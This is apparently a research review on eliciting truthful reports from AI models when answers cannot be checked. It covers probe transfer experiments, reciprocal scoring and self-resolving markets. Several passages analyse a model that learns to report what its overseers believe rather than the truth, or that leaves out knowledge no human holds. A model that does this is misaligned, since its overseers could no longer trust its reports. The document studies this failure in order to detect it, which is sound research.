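Flint (2020), in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, illustrates the problem by imagining a world that has machine learning but not Newton's laws. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts later positions very accurately. They want to know why the planets move as they do, so they train the network to describe the underlying laws in words. Nobody knows the right answer, so they can't check the description against it. The best they can do is reward descriptions that are short and plausible, which trains the network to produce whatever sounds plausible to them.

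Christiano calls the resulting behaviour the instrumental policy, which gives whatever answer will have the lowest loss. This policy predicts the record when a question resolves, and otherwise predicts whatever will satisfy the people or programs checking the answer, which is often human belief. One model can therefore answer as R on questions that resolve and as H on those that don't, and it would do very well in every comparison described so far.

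A commenter on Flint's reply questioned whether the network would have learned Newton's laws at all, since ancient astronomers predicted the sky without them. If the network hadn't learned them, no probe could extract them.

Flint concludes that people can't establish honesty by scoring a system's outputs and need to look inside it. He wants developers to rely more on design, where they understand why each part works, and less on searching through huge numbers of candidate systems. Christiano answered that the success of design in other fields is a reason for hope, but search performs far better in AI for now. Another commenter, who works on an AI architecture with a hand-written and fully legible learning algorithm, said that inaccessible information is still a very hard problem there because the system learns things nobody wrote down.

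A probe is a modest way to examine a model's internal activations. Researchers can select one using questions that resolve and then apply it to questions that don't, hoping that it detects the same feature in both.

### Transfer from questions that resolve

The closest test of this hope comes from Canavan and colleagues, who studied how methods developed on convenient data perform on less convenient data. One of their methods, easy-to-hard generalisation, trains a probe on an easy task with known answers and applies it to a hard task without labels. The easy task was to judge statements about which of two numbers is larger. This method takes the same step from checkable to uncheckable questions, although its training labels were already known, unlike outcomes that nobody knows yet.

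They compared this probe with several alternatives on two Llama 3.1 models:

- Prompting, in which the model judges each claim directly. In a "bootstrapped" version, it labels some examples, sees those labels in its next prompt, and repeats this several times.
- CCS and PCA probes, which use no labels.
- A probe trained on the CCS loss for the hard task plus a labelled loss for the easy one.
- Ensembles of 128 or 256 directions, either random or taken from PCA. One version weights each direction by whether it agrees with the majority so far, and another by its AUROC on the easy task. With the second weighting, a direction that scores 0.8 counts about 20 times as much as one at chance.

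Methods that used correct labels for the hard task served as a ceiling. Canavan and colleagues, like Burns and colleagues, used the answer key to choose the direction of label-free probes, which somewhat favors the probes.

The first challenge was a feature more salient to the model than truth. In the maths tests, the model saw a correct and an incorrect solution to a problem, and the researchers added the feature to one of them at random.

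| Data | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions | A professor endorses one answer | Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy |
| Maths solutions | Extra punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points |
| Maths solutions | Past or future tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| Political statements, with a prompt asking whether they are factually correct | Left-wing or right-wing leaning | All except the PCA ensembles matched political leaning better than correctness |
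| Comments on news sites, with a prompt asking whether they are sexually explicit | Toxicity | All except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better |

The professor is a simple case of predicted human belief, and it did far more damage than punctuation or tense. The results on political statements are a worse sign for transfer, because a probe that had learned to tell true from false on number comparisons ended up tracking political leaning. Salience may not be the only reason, since these tests used the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, which may not encode whether many of the statements are correct. Either way, a user without an answer key would see confident scores and no sign that the probe was tracking political leaning.

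The second challenge was an unbalanced training set. For example, most of the plans that a vault's owner checks might be safe, and without labels the owner doesn't know the proportion. If every claim is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so the normalisation step in CCS, which subtracts each group's average, should also remove the difference between true and false. CCS and PCA got significantly worse when all the maths solutions in training were correct. The same reasoning applies when all the solutions are incorrect, but in that case both probes did as well as on balanced data or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it.

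They also tested whether the methods could distinguish safe sequences of ten computer commands from sequences that download and run malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model. The balance of the hard data doesn't affect this probe because it isn't trained on that data.

This is the study's best result for transfer, since comparing numbers has little to do with spotting malware. But the same probe scored only 0.67 on the smaller model. Also, 58% of the safe sequences contained at least one command written by a weaker AI model, while none of the malicious ones did, so some of the probe's score could come from detecting the weaker model's style.

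For the third challenge, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value statements, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method gives extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the value statements. They measured this with

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / Var(X)

where G is the set of scores on maths and X is an equal mixture of both sets. It is 100% if every value statement gets the average maths score, and 50% if the two sets have identical distributions. Several methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, but no label-free or easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence of 60% or more. If the two sets have the same average, a figure below 60% means that the scores on value statements are more than 80% as spread out as those on the maths. CCS failed in a different way and largely sorted the examples by which dataset they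 came from.

A probe trained with correct labels for the maths and a target of 0.5 for the value statements did much better. Outcomes can't supply the 0.5 labels. Every question that resolves had an answer, so a training set of resolved questions contains no examples where the right response is that there is no answer.

Combining the methods sometimes helped, but no combination was reliable. Canavan and colleagues left out fine-tuning methods and AI systems that deliberately interfere with elicitation, and they concede that mixing maths with politics is unrealistic. They worry most that a method could pass every benchmark that has an answer key and still make unnoticed mistakes on the questions it was built for.

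### Why resolved questions are an unrepresentative sample

Suppose 5% of the questions that matter to an organisation resolve, and a probe answers 95% of those correctly. Its accuracy on all the questions could be anything from 4.75% to 99.75%. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about how the unresolved questions resemble the resolved ones.

The assumption is safe when chance decides which questions resolve. If a loose cable makes the scale in the vault lose one reading in ten at random, the other nine are a fair sample. They are not a fair sample if somebody cuts the cable before a theft, because the missing readings are the ones that would have shown the theft.

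In practice, whether a question resolves often depends on its answer, as in the example of the minister, or on what people can find out. Resolved questions also tend to be short-term and easy to measure. Because people eventually learn what happened, T and L (the model's prediction of what people will believe afterwards) agree on nearly all of them. When a question never resolves, no outcome corrects what people believe. A wrong explanation for a famous unsolved murder may stay popular indefinitely, so T and L can differ as much as T and H do.

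Researchers can measure how well a probe transfers between different kinds of questions that do resolve. They could select it on forecasts that resolve within a month and test it on ones that take a year, or select it on economics and test it on medicine. If accuracy falls steadily as the test questions become less like the ones used for selection, they shouldn't trust the probe on questions that are even less similar. If accuracy doesn't fall, that is moderate evidence that the probe will work on somewhat less similar questions, but its accuracy on questions that never resolve can't be tested directly.

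Paying to find out outcomes can also make the sample fairer, because many questions stay unresolved only because investigating them is expensive. An organisation could pick 40 of these at random and investigate them thoroughly. If the probe is right on all 40, its error rate on questions of this type is below about 7%, with 95% confidence. The choice must be random because investigators will otherwise favour cases that are easy to investigate. This method doesn't help when the evidence is lost, as with a question about a crowd in 1640.

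### Linking an unresolved claim to a resolved one

An unresolved claim often has consequences that do resolve. Let U be the claim that a company director privately opposes a merger, and R the claim that the director votes against it. (In this subsection R is an event, not the record predictor.) The rules of probability connect the two:

P(R) = P(R given U) × P(U) + P(R given not U) × (1 − P(U))

Outcomes that confirm P(R) do not necessarily confirm P(U). Suppose researchers ask about hundreds of similar directors, and 34% of them vote against their mergers, as would be expected under two very different explanations.

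| | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| Directors who privately oppose the merger, P(U) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Opponents who vote against it, P(R given U) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Other directors who vote against it, P(R given not U) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| All directors who vote against it, P(R) | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Those voting against it who really oppose it, P(U given R) | 0.53 | 0.94 |

In story A, few directors object, and most of those who do vote against. In story B, most directors object but keep quiet. Both stories are coherent, and both have the same expected Brier score on the votes, however many votes the researchers count. If T is story B and H is story A, the researchers can't use the outcomes to tell T from H.

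Solving the equation for P(U) shows what is missing. Write a for P(R given U) and b for P(R given not U):

P(U) = (P(R) − b) / (a − b)

Anyone who knows a and b from another source can calculate P(U). Even rough bounds help. If a is at least 0.8 and b is at most 0.2, P(U) must lie between 0.175 and 0.425, which excludes story B. But when a and b are close together, a small error in P(R) produces a large error in P(U). If a and b differ by 0.1, an error of 0.02 in P(R) changes P(U) by 0.2.

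The model being tested can't be that other source, because a reporter that gives H for U can also give conditionals that fit that answer. Some directors explain their real views in memoirs years later, and researchers could estimate a and b from those. But directors who write candid memoirs may also have been unusually willing to vote against their colleagues, so this approach again relies on transfer from an unrepresentative sample.

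Adding more consequences seems better. Suppose there are three: the director votes against the merger, sells shares, and declines to speak at the launch. If these are independent given U, there are seven unknowns, which are P(U) and the probability of each consequence given U and given not-U. The frequencies of the eight possible combinations of results give seven equations, because they must sum to 1. These equations generally have just two solutions, which are the same except that U and not-U are swapped. CCS has the same ambiguity, and one director whose real view is known could settle it.

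However, the solution describes whatever hidden yes-or-no fact makes the three consequences independent, and the calculation doesn't establish that this fact is U. It could be whether the business press has turned against the merger, since that might affect the vote, the share sale and the speech. A widely shared belief is a common cause of many things people do, so it is a strong candidate for the hidden fact.

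Links are most useful where science has already established the conditional probabilities. Doctors know how often a blood test is positive in people with and without a disease, because they have examined both groups by other means, so they can estimate how common the disease is in a new population from the test results alone. Nobody has comparable figures for private opinions or one-off political events.

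### Scoring forecasters against each other

Some economists and psychologists have tried scoring forecasts against other forecasts instead of outcomes. Karger and colleagues call their version reciprocal scoring.

1. Recruit forecasters with strong records on questions that resolved.
2. Split them into two teams that can't communicate.
3. Ask each person to predict the median forecast of the other team.
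4. Pay more the closer the prediction is to that median.

For a policy question, they ask how many people would die if the government did nothing new and how many would die if it adopted the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. This avoids confusing the effects of mask mandates with those of severe outbreaks.

It might produce honest forecasts because each person expects the others to be careful and well informed. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, describes the most accurate answer as the stable Schelling point (the answer people would settle on without communicating), as long as everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy.

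That condition matters because other agreements are just as stable. Karger and colleagues give the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all answer 0 without thinking, all answer 100 million after a quick search, or all answer 500 million after serious modelling. Nobody gains by being the only one to change. To exclude the low-effort answers, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always does the serious modelling, that the others know somebody like her is taking part, and that everyone who does it expects the others who do to reach the same answer. The prize also has to be worth the effort.

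Their formal model supposes that each forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about matching the others, with weight π. If someone's own estimate is t and they expect the others to average m, the best forecast is

f = (αt + πm) / (α + π)

In the model, everyone's information is unbiased and independent, and nobody has any other reason to expect a particular answer. Each person therefore expects the others to average t, so m = t and the best forecast is honest. But suppose a forecaster has an estimate of 500 million, thinks the others are complacent and will say 300 million, and gives the prize four times as much weight as the truth. The best forecast is then 340 million, and with a large enough prize it becomes just a prediction of what other people believe.

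Karger and colleagues recognise this problem and a similar one with private information. Someone who has read an important article in an obscure language would leave it out if the other team is unlikely to have seen it. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. That works for facts people can find. But if an AI system has worked out something that no human could, a team of any size will miss it, and the system would get the best score by leaving it out.

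Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that did resolve. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, for the end of that month. One group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes, and another for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, a standardised error where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the outcome group, −0.52 for the panel group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of possibilities each person considered, the outcome group did slightly better than the panel group (−0.61 against −0.51). Rewarding people for matching good forecasters therefore motivated accuracy about as well as rewarding them for predicting the outcomes. But everyone had access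 to the same public information, and no participant knew something important that the panel couldn't know.

In the second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

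Agreement between the teams could reflect the truth or the epidemiological models that both had read. The only forecasts in the study that resolved were too low, which is a reason for caution. The forecasters' median for deaths in 2020 with no new policy was 280,000, and the actual figure was nearly 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by late September. The forecasts about the policies themselves cannot be checked in this way.

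In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios that are hard to score objectively. It makes people explain and compare their reasoning on questions that ordinary tournaments leave out. The method looks useful for improving human forecasts and takes few resources.

### Self-resolving prediction markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, design a market that pays people without ever learning the answer. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and state a probability. After each one, the market closes with a small probability. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome. If it is r, a forecaster who moved the probability from q₀ to q receives

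r log(q/q₀) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

For example, someone who moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 gains 0.17 if the final forecast is 0.8, and loses 0.17 if it is 0.4. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, because too few people come after them to judge their forecasts.

Without that gap, a forecaster can score better by lying. In an example from the paper, the first forecaster's evidence supports a probability of either 0.49 or 0.99, and the second has hardly any evidence. Suppose the first forecaster's evidence supports 0.49. Reporting that honestly scores about −0.69, because even a forecast that matches the reference perfectly scores badly when both are near 0.5. If the first forecaster says 0.99 instead, the second believes and repeats it, and the first forecaster's score improves to about −0.06.

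The remedy is to let many more people add evidence before the market closes, so that the lie has little effect on the last forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues prove a bound on the effect that remains after k more people:

¼ × [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] × (1 − δ)ᵏ

Here η is the smallest probability of any piece of evidence, and δ measures how much the evidence depends on whether the claim is true. If both are 0.1, 52 more people are enough to bring the bound below 0.01. If δ is 0.01 instead, it takes 538 more.

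Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is then an equilibrium, which means that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that the forecasters are fully rational, share the same starting beliefs, and have evidence that is independent once the truth is fixed. There are other equilibria. Everyone could repeat the same number, but then nobody after the first person is paid. Everyone could also swap "yes" and "no" throughout, as in the mirror-image solution to CCS, but the researchers consider this less plausible.

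Independence is the assumption most likely to fail where people are confident and wrong. Suppose everyone learned about a subject from one textbook, which is right about 60% of disputed claims. Each person's evidence matches the textbook 70% of the time, and everyone treats it as independent evidence about the world. After 60 people, the market will nearly always give the textbook's answer a probability close to 100%, and that answer will be wrong about 40% of the time. Nobody is paid less as a result, because the last forecaster learned from the same textbook.

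Now suppose an AI system takes part and knows that the textbook is wrong about a claim whose final forecast is 0.99. The system loses 2.27 if it moves the probability from 0.5 to its own estimate of 0.05, and gains 0.64 if it moves it to 0.99. The payment therefore favours H over T by a wide margin, even though people would want to hear T in this case.

Using AI systems as the other forecasters doesn't obviously help. Two models that can't communicate might agree on the truth, but because they have learned from much the same text, they could just as easily agree on the usual human view or on a mistake they both picked up in training.

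There is also little practical evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues call testing their market the most important next step, and describe the results for related methods as mixed. The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) considers "market" a misnomer for the design. It is more sceptical about ordinary prediction markets that pay out on their own final price, comparing them to a bubble with no fundamental value. One market on whether scientific studies would replicate paid out on its final price because the replications took too long, and its forecasts were right 75% of the time. But the traders had expected real outcomes when they bet, so this result is not evidence that the method works.

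Panels of this kind could still be useful to researchers who already have a probe, because they produce a careful estimate of H on questions that no prediction market covers. The researchers could compare this estimate with the probe's answers and spend their investigation budget on the claims where the two differ most. Because these claims aren't a random sample, they couldn't be used to measure the probe's overall error rate. But each claim that an investigation settles would provide an outcome of the kind that separates T from H fastest.
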